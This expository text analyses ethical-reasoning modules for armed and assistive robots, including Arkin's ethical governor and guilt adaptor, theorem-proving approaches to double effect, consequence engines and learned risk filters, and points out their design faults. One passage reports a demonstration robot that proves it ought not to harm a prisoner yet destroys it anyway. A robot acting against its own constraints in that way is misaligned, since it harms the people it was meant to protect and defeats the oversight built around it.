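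Builders should also check how the rules handle missing evidence. The robot needs positive evidence that a target is an enemy before it may fire, which is a sensible precaution. But a prohibition blocks an attack only if its formula is true. If nobody has entered a new field hospital on the map and the sensors miss it, the formula will presumably be false and the prohibition will not protect the hospital. A rule that refused by default would require an assertion that the area contains no hospital before allowing an attack.

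### The order of the test

The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the target is sufficiently discriminated.
2. It checks every active prohibition. All the formulas must be false, and a single true one blocks the attack.
3. It checks the active obligations. At least one must be true.
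4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within the limit for the target's military necessity. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. It tells the "lethality permitter", the gateway between the controller and the actuators, to let the attack through.

The team's 2009 listing of the algorithm left out the condition in step 4 and went straight from the search to "engage target". The accompanying description included the condition, and Arkin and colleagues restored it in their later listing. But a robot programmed exactly as the first listing specified would have fired even after the search had failed. An error this serious was published in about twenty lines of pseudocode, so a full body of law written as rules will need very careful checking.

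Step 3 makes the governor stricter than the law because it blocks attacks that the law permits but no obligation requires. How much restraint this adds depends on how the commander words the obligations. In one of the team's scenarios, the obligation was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which applies to every enemy convoy the drone meets.

Giving prohibitions priority also avoids the kind of contradiction that the robot medic's two unconditional duties created. Every prohibition in the governor is about attacking, so the robot can always obey all of them by holding its fire, even if people die as a result.

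When the governor blocks an attack, the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports to the robot's planning software and the human commander which constraint caused the block, so that either can look for another approach. Dennis and Fisher value this ability to justify a decision explicitly. They also describe a later healthcare version that monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles. Like the original, it separates gathering evidence from applying rules, but it responds with words or gestures to cues such as raised voices.

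If a prohibition blocks an attack because a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm has the robot reclassify the target as a non-combatant and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner. The robot takes these steps only after a prohibition has blocked the attack, so they add no protection in a case like Sparrow's bombed column.

### The gathering in the cemetery

The team published two scenarios in detail. In both, the drone flies a set route and may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated "kill zones".

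In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone, and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator asserts that the target is discriminated, is a group of soldiers and is inside the kill zone. It also asserts that the target is near a cultural landmark, because the team had classified the cemetery as one. This last assertion makes the cultural-property formula true, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, without reaching the obligations or the proportionality search.

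Arkin and colleagues modelled this loosely on a real event, almost certainly one from Afghanistan in July 2006. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reported that American forces considered bombing more than 100 Taliban fighters but held off after watching them for some time and concluding that they were in a cemetery, probably at a funeral. The military did not say why it held off. NBC News reported that officers had wanted to fire missiles from a drone but that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries.

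The governor makes the same decision under a stricter rule. If NBC was right, a rule of engagement saved the fighters, and a commander could have changed that rule before the next mission. The prototype stores the prohibition in long-term memory as part of the laws of war and allows no exceptions. American officials told reporters at the time that they could not promise always to avoid such sites, because militants took cover in them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put cemeteries in their most sensitive category of protected sites but still allow commanders to take a site off the no-strike list in some circumstances. Arkin's team may have chosen the better policy, but the constraint's "origin" field labels that policy choice as law.

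The rule also protects the place whether or not a funeral is being held there. It would not have stopped an attack on the same mourners in an open field.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, even though the hospital is close. The team evidently wrote the hospital rule to block only attacks that would damage the hospital, whereas being near a cemetery is enough to block an attack. The obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor moves on to searching for a proportionate attack.

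The search relies on figures for each weapon, all of which the team invented. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of structural damage | Radius of harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 2,000 ft |

The drone in this scenario carries four Hellfires and two GBU-12s, which are 500-pound bombs. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and goes through the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It checks the prohibitions again for each position and discards any position that violates them, such as one from which the weapon would damage the hospital. For the remaining positions it estimates the "carnage", a measure that combines structural damage with casualties, and keeps the position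 with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target's military necessity, the governor repeats the process with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

Here the governor finds a position for the GBU-12 that damages neither building, and it approves the attack. The bomb may still kill the people in the taxi. No position would have removed all risk to civilians, and the rules allowed limited harm.

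But the governor had minimised harm only for the GBU-12. Its search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never evaluated the Hellfires. By the team's figures, a taxi more than 20 feet from a Hellfire's point of impact would have been safe. If "20%" means that each missile had an independent one-in-five chance of stopping the convoy, all four together had about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), compared with 90% for one GBU-12. The prototype never compares these options, though a conscientious commander might accept the lower chance to spare the people in the taxi.

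Arkin and colleagues base the search on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires that an attacker not intend to harm civilians and also try to reduce the harm as far as possible. A search that stops at the first acceptable weapon doesn't meet the second requirement. A programmer could easily make the search compare every weapon, but someone would then have to decide how much military effectiveness to give up for each civilian spared. The search also leaves out time, so the robot can't decide to follow the convoy until it has passed the taxi.

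### The number that settles the case

The governor decides whether the expected harm is acceptable by looking it up in a table. The team describes the values as hypothetical.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
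| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The team gave the mission a military necessity of 2, which permits low collateral damage, so the attack goes ahead even though it endangers the taxi. At 1, the governor would have forbidden the same attack with the same bomb, and at 3 it would also have allowed medium damage. Whoever assigns the number therefore decides whether the attack is allowed, and the governor cannot check whether the number is right. Whoever draws the line between "low" and "medium" damage has similar power.

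Even the team was inconsistent about the number. Its introduction to the scenarios calls the military necessity relatively low and sets it at 2, but its description of the convoy scenario calls the necessity moderate. If "moderate" means 3, the governor could have accepted medium damage, and the apartment building might not have been safe. This slip affects only the write-up of a simulation, but the same inconsistency on a real mission could determine whether people live.

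The prototype's use of the term "military necessity" is also misleading. It refers to a priority score used in place of military advantage in the proportionality test, not to the legal limit on force. Military advantage differs from one attack to the next, but the team gave all the small enemy units in the area the same score. A convoy carrying shells to the front would get the same score as one carrying empty crates away from it.

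At necessity level 5, the governor permits every level of damage, so no strike can fail the proportionality test. The prohibitions still apply, but they protect hospitals and cemeteries, not an ordinary street full of people. The law doesn't exempt strikes on important targets from proportionality. A designer could fix this by adding a fifth damage category, "extreme", and forbidding it at every level of necessity.

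### What two scenarios can show

The scenarios show that the governor's parts work together. Given the right assertions, it finds the relevant constraint, blocks one attack, modifies another and reports its reason. This was a useful result in 2009, when people could reasonably doubt that anyone could turn even a few legal rules into working software. The scenarios also show that the governor can restrain a controller that would otherwise attack everything, which slightly supports the claim that a weapon with an ethical reasoning module would do less harm than the same weapon without one.

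The scenarios don't provide an error rate, because the team wrote the rules, chose the situations and supplied the facts. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies gave the governor the information it needed from the start. The team also didn't compare the governor with soldiers, so the scenarios are not evidence for Arkin's stronger claim that robots could behave better than people. Scenarios with a hospital missing from the map, or a convoy that turned out to be carrying refugees, would have been more informative.

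### What a table leaves out of proportionality

A designer could correct some of the governor's faults by changing its numbers, but others come from using a table at all. Suppose "low" damage means up to three civilian deaths. An attack expected to kill three civilians then passes at necessity 2 as easily as one expected only to damage a shed, while an attack expected to kill four fails, however valuable the target. The governor also judges each attack separately. If the drone meets ten convoys and each strike is likely to kill two civilians, the governor can approve all ten strikes, although a commander might stop after the third.

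A table also can't account for facts that its designers didn't foresee. A commander might learn that the convoy's crew were about to desert, or that the taxi driver was waiting for a woman in labour. These facts affect whether the harm would be excessive, but the program has no input for them.

Armies use categories too. American analysts estimate civilian harm at up to five levels of increasing detail and give their results labels such as "4 Low" and "5 High". The Joint Chiefs of Staff have them work through questions very similar to the governor's test: whether the target has been positively identified, whether protected people or objects are within the weapon's range, whether a different weapon or method would spare them, how many civilians the attack is likely to harm, and whether that harm is excessive or requires a more senior commander's decision.

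The reply shows that categories have a place, but the American procedure uses them differently from the governor. In the 2015 version, a target was "5 High" if its casualty estimate exceeded a cutoff set for the operation by the president, the Secretary of Defense or, without guidance from them, the regional commander. The decision then went to a higher level, whereas the governor uses its table to make the decision itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn against treating the estimates as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They advise against holding fire on a lawful target solely because of an estimate, as a governor would do if it blocked an attack because of its own estimate.

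The United States dropped the cutoff in the 2018 version of the instruction. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon described this as one of the lessons of the war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that such numbers are critical because they force commanders to discuss in advance how many civilian casualties are acceptable. That is probably the best argument for the governor's table too. A written limit is crude, but people can read it and object to it before anyone dies, which is hard to do with a judgment a commander makes in a few minutes.

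The estimates themselves are still in use. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) includes a casualty-estimation worksheet and reference tables for the radius of each weapon's effects. The American tables draw on weapons tests, combat observations and physical models, so a real governor could use them in place of the team's invented figures. It could also copy the practice of referring decisions upwards. For example, it could approve attacks with no expected harm to civilians, block those above a fixed ceiling and refer the rest to a person. That would keep the benefit of a written limit without relying on a table to determine what is excessive, but it works only while the robot can contact someone.

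### Ethical behavioural control and artificial guilt

The governor is one of four parts in Arkin's architecture. Another, the Responsibility Advisor, deals with the operator's permissions and overrides.

Ethical behavioural control is meant to prevent the controller from proposing unlawful attacks. Arkin models a robot as a set of behaviours, each of which turns a stimulus into a response, and a coordinating function that combines the responses into one action. The governor checks the combined action, whereas behavioural control would require every behaviour to produce only permitted responses. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, explains the difference by analogy with the steam engine, whose governor gave Arkin's its name. He compares behavioural control to not shovelling in too much coal to begin with. Briggs quotes Arkin describing the design as "initial thoughts" that needed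 further research.

Even a finished version would not replace the governor, because permitted responses can combine into a forbidden action. For example, two behaviours might each fire a weapon whose expected harm is within the limit, while the combined harm exceeds it.

The ethical adaptor works after an attack. The robot estimates the civilian deaths, friendly deaths and property damage it caused and compares them with its prediction. If the damage is significantly worse than predicted, the adaptor increases a variable called guilt. As guilt rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Arkin and colleagues say the robot doesn't feel anything. Arkin reports in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that just under half of his survey's respondents thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, while three quarters were against anger.

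The calculation adapts a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty. In simplified form, guilt = a × (the sum of each kind of harm multiplied by its weight), where a gets smaller as the mission's military necessity rises. The full version also subtracts a guilt threshold set for each robot and adds a term for criticism from the operator. The designers chose these weights arbitrarily, as placeholders:

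| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allowed | 50 |
| Property damage beyond what military necessity allowed | 25 |

In the demonstration, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians, but the bomb kills two and badly damages a building. The mission has medium necessity, so the multiplier a is 0.75. The two deaths add 2 points, and the casualties and damage each count as one step above the allowance, adding 50 and 25. Guilt is therefore 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, which is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires and again causes unpredicted civilian deaths. Guilt then reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission, though the robot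 can still do reconnaissance.

The formula would fail if a programmer copied it literally, because of the infinite weight. No friendly soldiers died, so the first term is zero times infinity, which standard computer arithmetic evaluates as "not a number". A test for whether that is greater than 100 is always false, so the adaptor would never disable anything. The team's program must have handled this case somehow, since the demonstration worked.

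The weights also reflect moral judgments. One friendly death disables every weapon, but two civilian deaths add only 2 points by themselves. The total also depends on military necessity, so the same bombing would produce 77 points on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity, where a is 0.5. After two such bombings, the robot would have lost all its weapons if necessity were low or medium, but if it were high, the robot would have only 77 points and could keep some weapons. A commander who rates a mission as highly necessary therefore both allows more civilian harm in advance and weakens the robot's reaction when the harm is worse than expected.

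Arkin and colleagues argue that when the robot's predictions turn out to be wrong, the adaptor can only make it less destructive, which is better than having no such mechanism. That is a fair defence of what is really a safety cut-out, and it doesn't depend on the word "guilt". In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin also expects the change in behaviour to make similar incidents less likely. It may do so if the robot underestimated the bomb's effect. If the robot failed to see the civilians, a smaller weapon will kill fewer of them, but the robot will still fail to see them. The design includes a review after the mission that could trace the cause and add new prohibitions, but the team had not built that part.

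## Choosing how the module reasons: proof, prediction or learning

Arkin's governor compares a planned attack with a list of rules and a table of acceptable harm. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it can use only the distinctions its programmers thought of. Researchers have tried three richer ways of reasoning: searching for a proof that an action is permissible, simulating what would happen if the robot took it, and estimating its risk with a model trained on examples.

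### Acting only on a proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) explains how a robot could meet the requirement to prove each action permissible before taking it. The people in charge choose an ethical code, and programmers write it as formulas in a deontic logic. They add formulas for general truths, such as how time is ordered, and for the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. Before each significant action, a program called a theorem prover searches for a chain of valid steps from these formulas to the conclusion that the action is permissible. If it finds none, the robot doesn't act.

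Their main argument for proof is that people need to be able to trust the robot. Software that has passed a thousand tests may still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that its premises describe. They also wanted the prover to reason in steps like those mathematicians write, so that a human overseer could follow the proof.

But a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. If the camera software has labelled a shovel as a rifle, the prover can produce a valid proof that the robot may fire. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) accept that their system starts reasoning only after other software has turned sensor data into formulas, and that they took liberties in assuming this software works.

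They also explain the "Four Steps" into which Bringsjord's laboratory has organised its programme:

1. Choose one or more ethical theories, and formalise them so that they classify acts as obligatory, permissible, forbidden and so on.
2. Automate the proofs with a theorem prover.
3. Build the reasoning into the robot's operating system.
4. Install the result in a physical robot.

The steps don't favour any particular theory. Bringsjord and colleagues had completed only the first step in the military case they worked through. They had partly finished the second and fourth, and called the third incomplete, though they thought it needed no new research.

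### A logic for belief, intention and duty

Lawful conduct in war often depends on what people know and intend. A man who walks towards a checkpoint with his hands up may intend to surrender, and Arkin's true-or-false formulas have no operator for that. Bringsjord's laboratory uses a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It builds on the event calculus, in which events start and end states of the world, such as a bridge being intact. It then adds operators for what an agent perceives (P), knows (K), believes (B), desires (D), intends (I), says (S) and ought to do (O). A formula that forbids a robot to fire looks like this:

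O(robot, now, σ, ¬happens(action(robot, fire), now))

The formula means "in situation σ, the robot ought now not to fire". Programmers can also nest operators, for example to write that the robot believes that the driver intends to stop.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) explains why knowledge needs its own operator. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but doesn't know that the killer is Moe, who in fact owns it. Ordinary logic allows "the owner of the knife" to be replaced with "Moe" wherever it appears, so the agent both knows and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that every attack is permissible. The laboratory's theorem prover, ShadowProver, avoids this by temporarily replacing each statement about knowledge or belief with a single symbol,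 so that an ordinary prover can work on the rest without substituting names inside those statements.

The obligation operator also depends on the situation, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this blocks the standard contradictions of simpler deontic logics. But the operator doesn't rank the robot medic's duties, so someone has to decide which comes first.

### Double effect and the old hospital

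The doctrine of double effect is an old principle for judging actions that have both good and bad effects, and it is central to traditional just war thinking. The table gives the clauses as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state them and applies them to the 2021 military case. In that case, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy an old hospital where, according to its intelligence, terrorists are preparing to attack civilians.

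| Clause | Requirement | The old hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action is not forbidden in itself | Met: destroying a building is generally not forbidden in itself |
| 2 | The net good exceeds a set positive amount, γ | In dispute, because civilians may be inside |
| 3 | The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones | Taken as met |
| 4 | The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Taken as met |
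| 5 | The agent would rather not have to act | Left out, because it is hard to formalise |

To check clause 2, the module adds up the value of the states the action would start, subtracts the value of those it would end, and compares the result with γ. To check clause 4, it deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

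Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. Diverting the trolley onto a track where it kills one person passes the test, because the two would survive even if that person weren't there. Pushing someone in front of the trolley fails, because it wouldn't stop without his body. Simulating each case took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and checking clauses 1, 3 and 4 for both cases took about 1.1 seconds in total.

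The squad at the hospital receives conflicting reports from several sources. A high-altitude drone detects nobody in the building. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside. A soldier's wall-penetrating radar then shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a quick software patch, the low-altitude drone looks through a window and identifies two civilians with a car engine. The module concludes that clause 2 fails, so it does not approve the strike. ShadowProver took 2.87 to 3.82 seconds to process each report, or about 13 seconds for all four.

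The module's conclusion is right, but partly by luck. Its confidence depends on how many sources support each side, and at the end two count against the strike and one for it. One of the two is the high-altitude drone, which mistakenly reports that the building is empty, contradicting both the radar and the patched drone. Without that report, the count would have been one against one. Two faulty sensors could just as easily have outweighed an accurate one in favour of bombing.

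Clause 3 raises a different problem because the module needs access to the controller's intentions to check it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car satisfies the doctrine, although both do the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that the module can't verify a controller whose workings are hidden. This is a serious limitation now that many controllers are neural networks with no readable list of intentions. In the trolley test, the prover derived the intention from an obligation to save the two people, which the programmers had supplied.

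The formal version also weakens the 2006 principle. It treats clause 1 as met if the module *can't* prove that the action is forbidden, and it treats the absence of bad intentions the same way. If nobody has entered a prohibition, the action passes. (The printed formula for clause 1 has an extra "not", apparently by mistake, so it literally passes only actions that the module can't prove permissible.) The 2006 principle is much safer for a weapon, because under it a gap in the formulas leads to a refusal.

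### The gun-lockout simulations

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) uses the same methods to control a gun. The reasoning starts from the premise that killing is wrong because it stops the victim from pursuing any future goals. In the first simulation, ShadowProver proves that an attacker may not fire. The module can't prove that double effect overrides this prohibition, so the gun locks. In the second, police officers need to shoot the attacker to save four of their colleagues. The module proves that double effect permits the shot, so the guns stay usable.

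On an Apple laptop, with no special optimisation, the prover took less than a second to show that the first gun must lock and three seconds to show that the police guns must not. These times are encouraging for such an expressive logic. But a module given only one second to find an override would lock the officers' guns even though a valid proof existed, and three seconds is a long time in a gunfight.

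The simulations started with facts that would be hard for a real gun to obtain. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that the module must be able to find out what the person holding the gun intends. Their definition of preventing someone from reaching a goal also requires facts about what the attacker knows of the victim's desires and plans. Working out why someone is pointing a gun takes much more evidence than measuring where the barrel points, which a sensor can do.

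### Why a search for a proof may never end

The prover may also fail to finish. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can determine, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is provable. The laboratory's calculi contain first-order logic, so they have the same limit, as Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge.

No algorithm can always determine whether a conclusion is provable in first-order logic. A programmer can describe any computer program in first-order formulas so that a particular conclusion is provable exactly when the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always determine provability would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

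A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Suppose a module's formulas include the rule that every convoy has another convoy behind it, and the module tries to prove that some convoy is carrying wounded soldiers. It derives a second convoy from the first, a third from the second, and so on. It cannot prove that any of them is carrying wounded, but a simple search will keep trying the next one. A programmer can add a check for this loop, but Church's theorem means that no collection of such checks will catch every endless search.

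An engineer can avoid the problem by restricting the logic. If a module reasons about a fixed number of objects and moments, it can in principle try every combination of facts, so the search must end. The search may still be slow, since 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. Bringsjord's group prefers to keep the expressive logic. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest speeding up the reasoning with a library of common proof patterns, and note that engineers who verify software routinely cope with the same limit.

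A timeout therefore shows only that the module hasn't found a proof yet. Under the 2006 rule, the robot must not fire in that case. But if a programmer treats a timeout as "not provable" in the double-effect clauses, an unfinished search for a prohibition counts in favour of the attack. The clauses on prohibitions and intentions should therefore pass only if the module proves that the action is permitted and the harm unintended, or if it completes its search for a proof to the contrary and finds none.

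In the 2006 proposal, the robot's overseers also use an interactive proof tool to settle questions that the logic can't. This could work in a hospital when a decision can wait, but not at a roadblock where a car is 50 metres away.

### Four layers and a vengeful robot

Another way to save time is to use the slow logic only when the robot needs it. Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of lecture slides, reproduce the design of a four-layer "ethical stack":

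1. A fast, shallow check looks at every situation and flags those that need moral reasoning. Its design follows the framework behind Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*
2. A second layer looks for a similar case that the system has already decided.
3. If that doesn't produce a confident answer, the deontic cognitive event calculus takes over.
4. The last layer adds reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different, which clause 5 of double effect would need.

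The first layer is the weak point because the more careful layers never examine an attack that it fails to flag. A designer could require the third layer to approve every shot, but that would give up most of the time the stack saves.

The stack comes from *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014). Akrasia, or weakness of will, is doing something while believing one ought not to. The worry is that a military robot might derive that it must not execute prisoners in revenge and then execute them anyway.

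In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called Robert had orders to detain any "sparkbot", a type of enemy robot, without harming it. Sparkbots had knocked Robert over before, and Robert's program contained a desire to destroy them. In the first run, Robert proved that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, but the desire overrode this and it destroyed the sparkbot. In the second run, the ethical stack controlled Robert from the operating-system level, and the prisoner was unharmed.

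The engineering fault behind the robot's seemingly vengeful behaviour is realistic. Robert started as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added a module for managing detainees. Each module was harmless by itself, but the combination produced unlawful behaviour that testing each one alone would have missed. The demonstration is weak evidence that the stack works, because its designers wrote both the conflict and the solution.

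### Predicting what each action will do

In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a robot that chooses actions by simulating their results. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes its "consequence engine", which simulates what each available action will do to the robot and to the people nearby. The engine scores the result for each of them, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If the people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it can choose any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it must choose one that leaves them as safe as possible.

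Suppose someone is walking towards a hole. If the robot stays out of the way, the person will fall in, which scores 10 for harm. If the robot blocks the path, the worst result is a collision, which scores 4. The engine therefore makes the robot block the path, although it normally avoids collisions. Arkin's governor can only stop the robot from doing harm, whereas the consequence engine can also make it prevent harm.

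The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots that also stood in for the people. When one person was in danger, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. *New Scientist* reported in 2014 that the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 trials because it lost so much time switching between them. This was probably because the engine kept repeating its calculation without taking its previous choice into account. Each small movement could make the other person look like the better one to save, so the robot kept turning round. Requiring it to stick with a rescue unless another option became much better would probably have helped.

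In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) put a similar "Ethical Layer" on a humanoid robot and programmed it with Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect people first, then obey orders, then protect itself. A second humanoid robot played the human. In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous spot when it had no orders, went there when ordered to, blocked the human's path to danger, and stopped carrying out an order so that it could block the human's path.

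Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human, and both people walked towards danger. The robot always tried to save the slower one, who was further from danger and could have waited. The software looked for the single action with the best predicted total, and didn't consider saving the faster person first and the slower one afterwards. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this, although they had written all the rules and the rules were simple.

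The quality of the prediction matters as much as the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield assumed in their simulation that people walk in a straight line towards whatever they are looking at. That was true of the robots in the laboratory, but people under fire run, hide, or turn back for a child, and an enemy will try to behave unpredictably. A military module would also need models of the weapon's effects and of the buildings around the target. The engine still returns an answer when a model is wrong, and the answer contains no sign of the error.

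More detailed simulations take longer. The Ethical Layer ran about once a second, and the robot playing the human moved at no more than 3 centimetres per second, so it could travel about 3 centimetres between checks, while a car at 15 metres per second would travel about 15 metres in the same time.

The layer also intervened only if the best option scored clearly better than the worst. If all the options looked about equally bad, or no verdict arrived, the robot carried on with its existing plan. That may be acceptable for a robot walking across a room, but an armed robot should always have "hold fire" as an option and take it unless the engine has approved something else.

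### What a formal check of the predictions can prove

Dennis and colleagues tried to prove that a consequence engine makes the right choices. They rewrote the engine in a language that suited their model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They also replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid that had the hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

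The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if a human was in danger and the robot had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. It could not prove that no human would ever fall in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the human it needed to reach. One of the two humans had a 71.875% probability of falling in. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there it couldn't reach that human in time.

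Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole, every other action was predicted to do the same. This is a strong result about the engine's priorities, and a designer could get a similar one for a module that ranks attacks by expected civilian harm. But the proof takes the predicted outcomes as given. The same engine let a human fall in most of the time, because it looked only one action ahead and its first move put the robot in the wrong place.

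### Learned estimates combined with rules

The newest designs let a learned model deal with situations that nobody wrote down and use a simple rule to make the final decision. In Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, the governor receives a written description of a robot arm's next task. A small language model, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor turns this into a risk score:

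risk = 0.6 × (probability of unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The model correctly classified about 73% of 2,782 descriptions held back from training. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable descriptions and missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third. Its error on the training examples kept falling while its error on new ones rose, a sign that it was memorising the examples instead of learning general patterns. The model is DistilBERT, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so a modern model would probably do much better. But a weapon that failed to flag even 3% of unlawful attacks would still need another check.

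Because the model chooses between only two classes, all three terms in the formula depend on the probability that the task is unsafe. The total always rises with that probability, so any threshold on the risk score is equivalent to some threshold on the probability alone. The uncertainty term therefore can't make the governor more cautious about a doubtful task than about one that the model confidently calls unsafe.

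Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that corrects a learned controller's actions instead of simply allowing or blocking them. It looks for the action *u* that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + η × (total violation of the norms)

where u₀ is the action that the controller proposed and η sets how strongly the filter enforces the norms. The filter therefore changes the controller's plan as little as it can while reducing the violation.

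For example, suppose the controller requests a speed of 10 metres per second past a group of civilians, where the limit is 6. If each metre per second over the limit counts as one unit of violation and η is 4, the filter lowers the speed to 8, which still breaks the limit. It lowers the speed to 6 only if η is at least 8. Gradual correction can work well for speed, but a shot at a medic needs an outright veto, because no small adjustment would make it acceptable.

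The proposal's more useful feature is a running total of violations, which could stop a robot partway through a series of strikes like those on the ten convoys. Arkin's governor would evaluate each strike separately. In Batzorig and colleagues' illustrative results, agents with the filter stay within their limits, while conventional controllers drift outside them. Those results don't come from weapons, and someone would still have to decide how to measure and weight each violation.

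A "shield" is a filter that stops a learned controller from breaking a formal safety rule. GRACE, a recent architecture, keeps moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of the robot's goals. This kind of separation is probably the best way to use learning in a military robot. A learned model could estimate whether the people in view are soldiers or medics, and written rules could determine what the robot may do in response. Lawyers could then read the rules, and engineers could measure the model's error rate separately.

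A learned model almost always produces a score in time, so it rarely leaves the robot without a verdict. But it may give a confident score for a scene unlike anything in its training data. The module should treat an unfamiliar scene or a middling score as no verdict.

### When the deadline passes

Refusing to fire by default suits all three kinds of reasoning. The gun should need a fresh approval for each attack, and the approval should expire quickly, because a target that was lawful three seconds ago may have dropped his rifle or driven behind a school bus. If there is time, the module can pass the question to a person, along with its findings so far.

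When holding fire would let people die, an engineer can sometimes have the module do the slow reasoning in advance. For example, a robot that guards a field hospital against rockets may have only a few seconds to shoot one down. Before the mission, its module could prove that shooting down an incoming rocket is permissible under certain conditions, such as when no aircraft is nearby and the debris will fall on empty ground. During the attack, the robot would only have to check those conditions, which it can do in milliseconds with a short list of rules.

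The same approach doesn't work for a decision that depends on details nobody can know beforehand, such as whether a man running towards a checkpoint is attacking or fleeing. The robot can't prepare a proof for every such person, and a prediction or a learned estimate may be wrong. But instead of shooting, the robot can use the time for actions such as closing a barrier, sounding a warning or backing away. A module that checks only attacks won't generate these options, so the robot's planner has to generate them before time runs out.

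## Placing the module in the operating system: the argument for an ethical substrate

An ethical reasoning module can stop an unlawful attack only if every command to fire has to pass through it. However well it reasons, it cannot stop an attack if someone has deleted it or if another program can fire the gun without going through it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore propose building the ethical reasoning into the robot's operating system, as a layer they call the ethical substrate.

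### The hospital robot and the stolen robot

The argument starts with two stories. The longer one is set in 2084, when robots do most of the nursing. A company called Illium Health runs robots that care for terminally ill patients. A financial collapse has led to the removal of the robots' expensive ethical controls. Illium finds that its robots' lack of empathy is shortening patients' lives and hurting profits, so it buys an empathy module called COLT from a start-up. Its chief robotics officer sees no ethical risk and approves the module.

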